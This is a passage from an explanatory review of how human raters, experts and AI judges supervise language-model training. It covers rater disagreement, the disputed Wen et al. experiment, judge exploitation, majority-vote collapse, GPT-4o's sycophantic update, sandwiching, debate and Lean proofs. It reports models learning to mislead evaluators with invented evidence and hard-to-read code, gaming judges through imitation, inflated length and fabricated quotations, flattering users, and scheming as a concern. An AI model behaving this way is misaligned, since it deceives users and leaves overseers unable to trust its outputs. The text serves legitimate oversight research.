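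When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from the second collection, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. The less consistent raters also scored harm about 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency was not neutral noise. Part of this link may come from how the researchers measured consistency, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Many labels therefore depend on whose ratings are counted, but the new labels aren't necessarily better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

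Filtering for consistency would not catch the drug-dose rater, because she remembers the leaflet and would choose the usual dose every time. It would catch a rater who had no idea and tossed a coin, although random errors do much less damage to training. A company that keeps only consistent raters may therefore end up with a larger share who hold a settled but mistaken opinion.

### Hiring the experts

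Companies can hire specialists as raters instead. For *Expertise as Proxy*, Pota interviewed people who do this work through platforms such as Surge AI and Outlier. Developers and platforms usually count people as experts if they have a master's degree or a doctorate in a relevant field. Pota argues that this standard works in science and engineering, where experts tend to converge on one answer, but reduces expertise to remembering facts in the humanities and social sciences, where debate is part of the work. The platforms also don't make clear how they decide who is an expert, and they withdraw the title arbitrarily, so a company may not know how much expertise the title guarantees.

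Even well-qualified experts can disagree badly. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to messages about mental health. They first spent 90 minutes going through the scales and practising together, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and how much harm it might do.

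The researchers measured the three psychiatrists' agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. The results ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything below 0.40 is poor by convention. Averaging their scores raised the overall figure from 0.27 to 0.53, which counts as fair.

The lowest figure was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer acknowledged the limits of an AI. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 92% of the answers. Psychiatrist A gave a 4 to 170 answers, and C gave a 2 to 163 of those. In interviews, C explained that an answer deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested seeing a professional. Both understood the scale but disagreed about what an AI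 ought to do.

Some of this disagreement would matter less in training on comparisons. The intraclass correlation that Jafari and colleagues used counts a strict rater and a lenient one as disagreeing even if they rank all the answers in the same order. A second statistic was negative for boundaries, which they take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low, but a consistent difference in strictness can also make it negative. The psychiatrists might have agreed more often if they had been choosing the better of two answers, though C gave nearly everything a 2, so C's scores show few preferences between answers.

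Jafari and colleagues also stress that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. But in their own figures, disagreement was very slightly higher for answers that might reinforce hallucinations, and the most and least divisive topics differed by only about a seventh of a point on the five-point scale. The low agreement across all the topics matters more.

An expert may not agree with her own earlier ratings either. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. When some of them scored proposals again about three months later, 37.5% of the scores were unchanged and the rest moved by one point. The reported percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been very small.

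Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to write down their criteria, and used them to adjust a small language model to score as each expert did. The model was less accurate with the criteria than with only the expert's professional background for seven of the nine experts, equally accurate for one and more accurate for one. The experts may have been unable to put their real standards into words, or they may have rationalised their scores afterwards. The model or the editing method may also have made poor use of the text. If the first explanation is right, a company can't fully convey an expert standard to lay raters by having experts write the guidelines.

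### One expert standard or several

How much this disagreement damages the idea of an expert standard depends on what the experts disagree about. If two pharmacologists recommend different doses for a patient with failing kidneys, at least one of them may be wrong, and a trial could show which. "The correct dose" still refers to one thing, much as the name of the disease does for Woodfield's scientists who defer to one another. The disagreement only weakens the company's evidence about that dose, and the company can improve its evidence by asking more pharmacologists.

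No trial would settle psychiatrists A and C's disagreement over whether an AI must always say that it isn't a professional, although a trial could show what happens to users when it does. An instruction to choose "what a psychiatrist would call appropriate" therefore doesn't specify a single standard on this point. If the company averages A's 4 and C's 2, it trains its model towards a 3, which may not match any psychiatrist's view of good care. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their approach before rating and that developers keep their ratings separate. The developers then have to decide openly whose approach their model should follow, which is a question of authority rather than evidence.

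A gap between lay people and experts means little until researchers have compared it with the gap between one expert and another, as Kumar and colleagues did. If a company used A's scores as the answer key for boundaries, C would look like a very poor rater despite being a certified psychiatrist. The experts who took GPQA were wrong on at least a quarter of the questions, so even in science a single expert's verdict is an imperfect guide to the correct answer.

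### From ratings to training

To predict that training would go wrong, researchers would need to know which kinds of question lead raters to prefer a wrong answer to a correct one more than half the time. That requires many ratings of competing answers to the same question, sorted by features a model can detect. The medical studies had people score answers individually and averaged the results over about 30 answers of each type, which can hide a few kinds of question on which nearly everyone is fooled.

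Training also changes which mistakes the raters see. Suppose a model makes ten kinds of mistake equally often, and raters always reject nine of them but always accept the tenth. Their false positive rate in a rating study would be 10%. If the model is trained on their marks, it will tend to stop making the nine kinds they reject, but nothing will discourage the tenth. Once all its remaining mistakes are of that kind, the same raters will have a false positive rate of 100%, even though they are no less careful than before.

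Poor ratings can also do less harm than a rating study would suggest, because the model may never discover the answers that fool people.

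## Experiments that train models on the judgements of limited raters

Only a training run can show whether a model finds the answers that fool people. The best-known experiment is by Wen and colleagues, who released it in 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They picked tasks with an answer key, trained models on imperfect substitutes for human judgement, and then had people without the key judge the models' answers. People approved more of the wrong answers after the models were trained than before. However, in December 2025 another team reported flaws in the training that weaken the conclusion, and their critique appeared at ICLR in 2026.

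### Reading questions and programs

The first task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which take most people around 15 minutes to read. Several people with no time limit had determined the correct answers. Wen and colleagues reduced the options to two, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with its problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

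The people who judged the results were fairly skilled. For the reading questions, the researchers hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, after dropping ten others in a trial round. For the programs, they hired ten computing and engineering students who knew Python well. Time was the main limit, at three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. The evaluators had the whole passage for each reading question and could run each program on their own tests, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

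People couldn't score outputs fast enough for training. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues fitted one reward model to people's earlier judgements of answers and arguments on the same kind of task, and a second, more general one to choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and pick the better reply. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest of the supplied tests. Passing those two tests had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' approval, compared with 0.49 for true correctness and 0.63 for another evaluator's verdict.

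They then trained two small models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, and sampled 250 questions for each task. Evaluators judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which, and no evaluator saw the same question twice.

| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
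| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare wrong answers to the same questions. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than random guessing, though the researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection, so being unsure about a correct answer counted as an error.

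The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. The result also did not depend on a few gullible people, since the error rate rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting.

The evaluators' comments suggest how training changed the models. Before training, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up, including invented statistics, was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions. Evaluators found this code hard to follow, so they relied on their own tests. In one case the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the supplied tests. The original model's program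 passed 58.3% of the supplied tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward, and had people judge answers to 160 of the same questions. This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate went up much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. On the reading questions, the model had learned to pick the right option but not to explain it well, and many evaluators answered that they weren't sure. Because the same kind of training did much less harm with a correct reward, the comparison supports the view that the imperfect rewards caused the damage. A company comparing these models on approval alone could also have preferred the ones trained on imperfect rewards, which had learned less.

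### The story the reward model never saw

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the code from this experiment, which they had meant to build on. When they repeated the reading experiment with the general reward, the score rose while accuracy fell a little, as in the original. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

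Chandna and colleagues looked for the cause and found that the reward model was never given the story. It scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs, but the paper never discusses the story's omission.

The model in training also saw little of each story, because the code cut it off after roughly a tenth of its usual length. Using GPT-4o, Chandna and colleagues estimated that the fragment didn't contain enough to settle the question in 86% to 88% of cases. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

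A model that hasn't read the relevant part of the story has little reason to believe either answer, so it loses nothing by arguing for whichever sounds better. So on most of the reading questions, the experiment tested how persuasively a model learns to argue for a guess. Some real learning may still have been possible, since accuracy rose when Wen and colleagues rewarded it directly. If that run used the same fragments, the model probably picked up clues from the remaining text or from the wording of the options.

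Chandna and colleagues then fixed the set-up by giving both models the full story and replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also rewrote the prompts to have the model reason before choosing an answer, instead of answering first, and to tell the reward model which quotations really came from the story. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the score rose with it.

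Chandna and colleagues had changed several things at once, so they also ran a test without the full story that kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the score rose. They write in their summary that the two gaps in the text were entirely responsible for the original pattern. Their test is evidence against this, because the pattern disappeared while both gaps were still there. The older model or the older prompts must have contributed.

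Chandna and colleagues report that the original team defends the gaps as part of the design. The team argues that real evaluators have too little time to check a long article against every argument, so a reward model without the article imitates them. They add that popular training software also cuts long inputs short, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may have to accept this. They say they never instructed the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so, and they still describe the result as unintended.

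The reply is reasonable for the reward model, because some raters don't open the document. But the reward model is still more limited than the people in the study, who had the story beside them and could look up a quotation within three minutes. The reply is much less convincing for the model in training, because a company with hurried raters would normally still let its model read the text it has to answer questions about.

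Chandna and colleagues left much of the original study untested. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how often people would wrongly approve the repaired model's answers. They also did not rerun the reading experiment with the task-specific reward, although that reward model was not given the story either. Each run took about three days on eight high-end processors, and they had an academic budget.

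They inspected only the programming experiment. About a third of its problem descriptions were too long for the model's input and lost their endings. The code also capped programs at 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. Even so, they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result. They also accept the general claim that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, which the theorems of Friedl and colleagues make precise. They object that this experiment gives little evidence about how strong the incentive is in normal training.

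The programming result is therefore the better evidence, though it comes from ten evaluators and a small model. It shows that a model rewarded for passing two easy tests can learn to pass other easy tests written by people who were not involved in its training.

### Missing text and missing skill

The dispute shows that a judge can be limited by a lack of information or a lack of skill, which are easy to confuse. Before it was repaired, the reward model couldn't see the story. Once it could, training on its scores raised accuracy by more than twenty points. The drug-dose rater has the whole text but lacks the skill to judge it, and more time with it wouldn't give her that skill.

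None of the three original settings trained a model on the judgements of people like her. The programming evaluators were most like her, since they could see everything and still missed faults, but the reward in that setting was a fixed rule about two tests. Studies that use AI models as judges come closer to her case, because a judge can be too weak for a task even when it has the full text.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) had recent models compare a section of a paper written by a human expert with one written by a model, either by choosing the better one or by scoring each against a list of criteria. The model-written section won in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which models did the writing and judging, although the judges had all the relevant text. The researchers reversed the result by tuning the criteria on a set of good human-written sections, which in effect gave the judge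 examples of the expert standard. They assumed that the expert's section was always better, which is plausible on average but surely not true in every case.

Gupta and Joshi describe a study in medicine that is even closer to the drug-dose case. A weak model judged answers against a list of medical criteria. Before training, it wrongly credited about 10% of the criteria that an answer had not met, according to a panel of stronger models. During training, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model being trained was newly getting credit. At first 39% of these new credits were wrong, and later 65% were, so a growing share of the apparent progress consisted of mistakes by the judge. The 10% was a share of unmet criteria, not of new credits, so these figures don't mean that the judge became six times worse. A stronger judge showed no such trend, which suggests that the judge's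 skill made the difference.

In another study from their survey, training with judges that were right 81% of the time or less made the model worse, while training with judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. Random errors should only have slowed the improvement, so the weaker judges' errors probably followed patterns that the model could learn.

A better judge doesn't always solve the problem. In a third study, researchers trained models using judges that reasoned at length before giving a score, and used another "gold" judge to represent the true standard. The trained models learned to produce answers that fooled the gold judge too. A company that checked its training against a panel of experts would have to consider that its models might fool the experts as well.

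### Rewarding agreement when nobody knows the answer

Some researchers have removed the outside judge. In the usual method, a model answers the same mathematics problem many times and is rewarded for every attempt that matches its most common answer. The method assumes that the majority is usually right, as does pooling raters' votes.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a small model this way on about 17,000 problems and compared it with a model trained on the true answers. At first the two did about equally well on three competition tests, and the majority-trained model was sometimes ahead. Later the majority-trained model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In one such run reported by Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 training steps. In a run from another study, the model's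 accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose.

He and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that give the majority answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the current model. If one round of training went all the way to its optimum, the new share would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}$$

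If $e^{1/\beta}$ is 3 and the majority answer starts with 40% of the attempts, its share grows to 67%, 86% and then 95% over three rounds. Real training moves the share in the same direction, but only part of the way each round. The formula doesn't include correctness, so the share of a majority answer grows the same way whether the answer is right or wrong.

The method works at first because a model that doesn't know how to solve a problem tends to give scattered wrong answers. Suppose the most common answer is wrong and 20% of the attempts give it. Those attempts are wrongly rewarded, but most of the other 80% are also wrong and correctly get a reward of zero. At the start of training in one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. As training goes on, more attempts converge on the wrong answer and are rewarded for it,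 so a judge that was accurate enough at the beginning becomes a bad one.

He and colleagues tuned the method extensively but could only delay the collapse, to about 1,000 steps at best. They also trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. Its final answer changed from wrong to right or right to wrong on three of them. On the other 22, it became more confident in the answer it already tended to give. Training on small sets of problems did not cause collapse and could improve performance on other problems.

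Measured reward and accuracy diverged in these experiments only because the model could raise its reward without becoming more accurate, not because anyone was fooled by a persuasive argument. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how people respond to rhetoric, but a useful warning to a company that sees reward rise and has no answer key to check it against.

A small number of true answers seems to help a good deal. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained models on another model's opinions of their answers. Where the researchers could check, this worked about as well as training on true labels, but under prolonged training the models learned to game the evaluator. Adding a few true labels, or stopping early, reduced the problem. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse under majority voting when the researchers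 chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. A company that wanted to use pharmacologists sparingly would likewise have to find the questions on which its other judges were misleading.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case from a widely used product is the GPT-4o update discussed earlier, which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI finished releasing it in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The model had become sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

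OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, it said it believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Feedback from users' clicks had probably made this worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's checks before the release had mostly been encouraging. The new model did well on the standard tests. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old model, and the new model's users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for it. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and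 later called this the wrong decision.

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked and then tested it partly by whether users liked it. If people tend to approve of flattery, both the training and the test will favour a flattering model. The expert testers instead judged the model by a written description of how it should behave and by their own sense of it.

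In this case, a company's training moved away from its intended target while approval stayed high, but the cause is uncertain. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish results from a training run without the clicks. The episode also gives no false positive rate, because the fault was more in the model's manner and judgement than in its factual accuracy.

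These users differ from paid raters in more than pay. A paid rater usually judges answers to somebody else's question. She has instructions, and she may have had training and a bonus for accuracy, as the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study did. A user has asked about her own life and may be hoping for a particular answer. She rates replies only when she feels like it, and nobody has told her what a rating should mean. Her thumbs-up may mean only that she enjoyed the reply, whereas the drug-dose rater at least meant "correct by the standard of pharmacology" when she marked answer A.

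Users do have the advantage of knowing their own circumstances, and some later find out whether the advice worked, which a rater almost never does. A click made seconds after reading the answer captures little of this, and OpenAI responded to the episode partly by promising to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Chandna and colleagues make the same distinction between users and paid annotators. They accept that training on users' reactions has produced misleading models in real products, but think Wen and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about whether ordinary training on paid ratings does so too. Paying a rater removes her personal interest in a pleasing answer but doesn't teach her pharmacology, and the drug-dose rater chose answer A even though she had nothing to gain from it.

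## Experiments that help the rater recognise a correct answer

The rater who chose the usual dose had only the two answers and her memory of a leaflet to go on. Her employer could also have given her a pharmacologist's answer key, an explanation of each answer, a second model's criticism of the first, or a program to do the checking. With any of these, she would still have to trust something she can't check. The answer key gives her the expert's verdict, the explanations and criticism give her reasons to weigh, and the program gives her a test she can run without understanding why it works.

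### Sandwiching

To measure whether help lets raters recognise correct answers, researchers need people who know the answers but withhold them until the end. Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment of this kind in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), using medical advice as her example. The language model GPT-3 had learned a great deal about illness, and she thought it could probably advise her better than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to write like a random internet user.

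Cotra suggested choosing a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, so that the two groups sandwich it. The less capable group then tries to reproduce the more capable group's judgements, with whatever help researchers can devise. She agreed with a reader that the experts should contribute nothing to the training, not even data. People supervising a system that is better than every expert will have no expert to consult. The same reader warned that the problem is centuries old. For example, a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract but relies on a lawyer for the law usually ends up with a worse contract than if she knew the law herself.

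Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version. People answered multiple-choice questions with and without a language model to chat to. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of specialised exam questions. The others came from QuALITY and were about a story, which people couldn't read in full within the five-minute limit.

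| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model's help closed 55% of the gap between people and experts on the exam questions and 63% on the story questions. People with the model also beat the model alone, so they were not just copying it.

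On the story questions, participants could test the model's answers against the text by asking for a supporting quotation and then looking for it. On the exam questions they had no text to consult, and Bowman and colleagues did not allow web searches. They instead checked whether the model's answers were consistent, for instance by asking about each option separately and clearing the conversation in between.

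Cross-examination seems to have led people to make more of the same mistakes. Pooling four people's answers raised accuracy by nine points on the story questions but by less than three on the exam questions, as expected if they all believed the same false statements. When the pooled answer to an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

The experiment was also small and lenient. Each task had five participants, and Bowman and colleagues left out the best one, who had beaten the model unaided. The others saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Raters could not learn this way in a field where nobody has the answers.

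*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares the same three groups using newer models. Novices with ordinary internet access got about 5% of specialised biology questions right. Novices with language models got over 17% right, often close to or above the experts' scores. This is a large gain, but more than four in five answers were still wrong. Where aided novices only matched the models working alone, they may have just copied the models' answers.

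### An answer key or a scoring guide

The most direct way to help a rater is to supply the right answer, written by someone who knows it. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels*, asking whether a model acting as a judge can grade answers to a question it can't answer itself. They collected 200 questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance, had six models answer them, and had analysts with finance degrees mark the responses. Each judge then had to pick the correct response from pairs in which only one was correct. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the analysts as a kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

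| Key given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Its own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| A human-written answer | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Without a key, GPT-4o was poor at judging answers to questions it had got wrong. Giving it its own answers didn't help, though the drop from 0.28 to 0.14 is within the margin of error. With a human-written key, it judged answers to these questions almost as well as answers to questions it could answer itself.

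The key has to be correct, but a person need not write it. GPT-4o's answers worked about as well as human-written ones once people had verified them. When Krumdick and colleagues deliberately put mistakes into the keys, judges' agreement with the analysts fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 for judges with no key. Of the 40 GPT-4-written keys that the researchers took from MT-Bench, a widely used test, 15 were already wrong or inconsistent.

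Krumdick and colleagues also report that a small model with a good answer key judges better than GPT-4o with its own answers. Their figures support this for marking single responses (0.63 against 0.52), but not for choosing between two (0.56 against 0.64). A key therefore makes up for much, but not all, of what a judge doesn't know.

With an answer key, the rater no longer has to recognise the correct dose. She only has to check whether an answer agrees with the key, and trust whoever wrote it. Even this check takes some understanding, since programs that only measured how similar each response was to the key did worse than the weakest model judge. Keys are attractive to a company because a pharmacologist can write one once and lay raters can then mark any number of answers to that question. But every new question needs a new key, and the finance questions took about an hour each to create.

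A scoring guide lists what the rater should look for in a good answer, such as a dose adjusted for kidney function, so one guide can cover many questions. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) reports that a leading model agreed with expert consensus far less without calibration to experts' reasoning, and that repeatedly rewriting its instructions did not close the gap. This is hard to reconcile with Lin and colleagues' finding that experts' written criteria mostly made a small model worse at imitating those experts. Guides probably work best where experts can say what they look for.

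A guide gives the rater a set of small tests. She has to trust that the set is complete, because a model can learn to pass every test and still make mistakes that the tests don't cover.

### Explanations and evidence

If nobody has written a key, a model can still explain why an answer is right, but it can often explain a wrong answer just as fluently. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured what such explanations do to people's judgement of everyday questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For each of 100 questions they took the correct answer and a wrong one, and had GPT-4o write an argument for each answer and an argument against it. People rated the answers from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). These are the averages for the half of the questions that concerned social situations:

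| Shown with the answer | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 |
| Argument for it | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| Argument against it | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 |
| Both arguments | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |

Every kind of argument made it harder to tell correct answers from wrong ones. A wrong answer with an argument in its favour scored slightly higher than a correct answer with an argument against it. On the other half of the questions, which tested general knowledge, the correct answer scored higher in the same comparison, 3.28 to 2.86.

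Oddly, people rated correct answers lower when shown arguments for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers take this to mean that it is only plausible. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so different raters may explain some of the changes.

Almost everyone is an expert on questions like these, but the rater judging drug doses has much less knowledge to check a persuasive argument against. An explanation gives her reasons, but it is evidence only if the model could not have defended the other dose equally well, and she has to trust that it couldn't.

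Raters seem to benefit more from seeing the evidence behind an explanation. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), people checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict, and different groups saw different parts of this work. The study concentrated on 280 sentences about which the assistant was unsure. Its verdicts on these were right 60.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people working alone.

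People who saw only the search results and quotations got 73.3% right. They did better than unaided people on the sentences the assistant had judged correctly (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse on the others. People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict got about 85% right when the assistant was right, but did worse than unaided people when it was wrong, so overall they gained nothing significant. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the same difficulty in helping judges who can see the output of an AI that is usually right.

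Jain and colleagues tried nine kinds of help, so the four-point gain from quotations could be partly luck, although a larger group with the same help later scored 75.1%. By a third round of experiments, raters had improved with practice, from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of 1,918 sentences without help. Quotations no longer affected their accuracy, and seeing the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered it.

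A quotation gives the rater something she can use to test the answer herself. A line about failing kidneys from a dosing table might well have led her to answer B. But she would have to trust the website and the assistant's choice of passage, and decide whether the line applied to this patient.

### Critics and debates

In debate, two models defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and a judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2018, hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than lying convincingly. Debate also lets Goldman's novice see how each side responds to the other's points, which two separately written answers would not show.

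*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on claims about little-known science and technology. About half of the participants began with a false belief about their topic. Among participants who read a debate, the share who chose the correct one of two statements rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants had a single AI adviser, which argued for the correct statement in some cases and the wrong one in others, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

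The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but it started from a low point: 38 of the 92 people were right before the debates and 53 were right afterwards. Guessing would get 46 right on average, and 53 is not clearly better than that. The debates corrected some false beliefs but didn't make these people reliable judges. Accuracy was higher, at 65.3%, when Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes and gave confident voters more weight. Letting people discuss a debate after reading it didn't improve accuracy any further.

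Other results vary. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who read debates about COVID-19 reached 70.1% accuracy. Jain and colleagues found that a one-round debate about their sentences did not help, possibly because raters ignored it. When Carro and colleagues used models as judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

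The debaters' own knowledge may explain some of this. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. But a bigger gap in ability can also make oversight harder. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of four games in which every method of oversight, including debate, succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

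The debaters stayed the same in all of the experiments above, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on the judge's verdicts. The model, from Google's Gemini family, solved mathematics problems and wrote a criticism of each solution. A weaker model then judged eight times whether the solution's final answer was correct. The reward for the solution was the share of "correct" verdicts, and the reward for the criticism was the remaining share. Kenton and colleagues had the true answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

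Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The solver had learned to insert remarks that imitated the judge, and 60% of the way through training it did this in almost every solution. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy reached 74.7% and held steady. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. The steadiness matters more than the two extra points, because a company without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

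The critic learned to exploit the judge as well. In early runs its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this with limits of up to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle mistake. They had told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training it rarely did, because attacking them brought more reward. When they weakened the judge by removing its step-by-step reasoning, the critic won by inventing quotations. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the damage.

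This weakened judge is a closer match for the drug-dose rater, who can't work out a dose herself. The ordinary judge could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. A critic gives the rater reasons and sometimes a way to test an answer, such as a line in the patient's notes that the answer overlooked. She has to trust that the side that is right can show her the other's mistake in a way she can check. If she gets conflicting claims from two models about whether failing kidneys clear the drug slowly, she has no way to choose between them.

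### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a program can replace the judge. A proof in the language Lean spells out every step so explicitly that a fairly small program can confirm that each follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The program rejects any proof with an invalid step, however persuasive the writing is.

Suppose a mathematician receives a ten-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take her almost a year, but she could have Lean check it instead.

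If Lean accepted the proof, she could accept it too without following its argument, but she would still have to make sure that it proved the right thing. The hypothesis is about a function of complex numbers called ζ (zeta), and the formal statement has to amount to this:

$$\zeta(s) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

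The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of ζ, apart from the negative even numbers, has real part ½. A mistake in writing this statement in Lean could make it trivial to prove. For example, the simplest formula for ζ, the sum $1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \dots$, works only where the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, and ζ has no zeros there. If someone limited the statement to that region, there would be no zeros to consider, so Lean would accept a short proof that was valid but gave no evidence about the Riemann hypothesis.

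This reverses the drug-dose rater's difficulty. Her words refer to the correct dose, but she can't tell which answer gives it. Lean users can tell whether a proof meets the formal standard, but they have to confirm that it is the standard they had in mind. That takes mathematical knowledge, but only of the statement and the definitions behind it, which many people can examine. Lean users also have to trust the checking program and the axioms.

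A program could check part of the drug-dose answer in the same way. It could confirm that half of 200 milligrams is 100 milligrams and that the answer followed a given dosing rule, but not that the rule is right for patients with failing kidneys, which would take evidence from patients.

### Work without a reliable check

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task crisp when success is verifiable and experts agree on it, as with proving a theorem. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria, though some are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. The paper is about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

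Its main example is a plan to have AI systems do the research meant to make their successors safe. The research would end with an estimate of how likely the next system is to be scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goals. Nobody can safely test this by giving the system a chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much it reveals about the system's behaviour after release.

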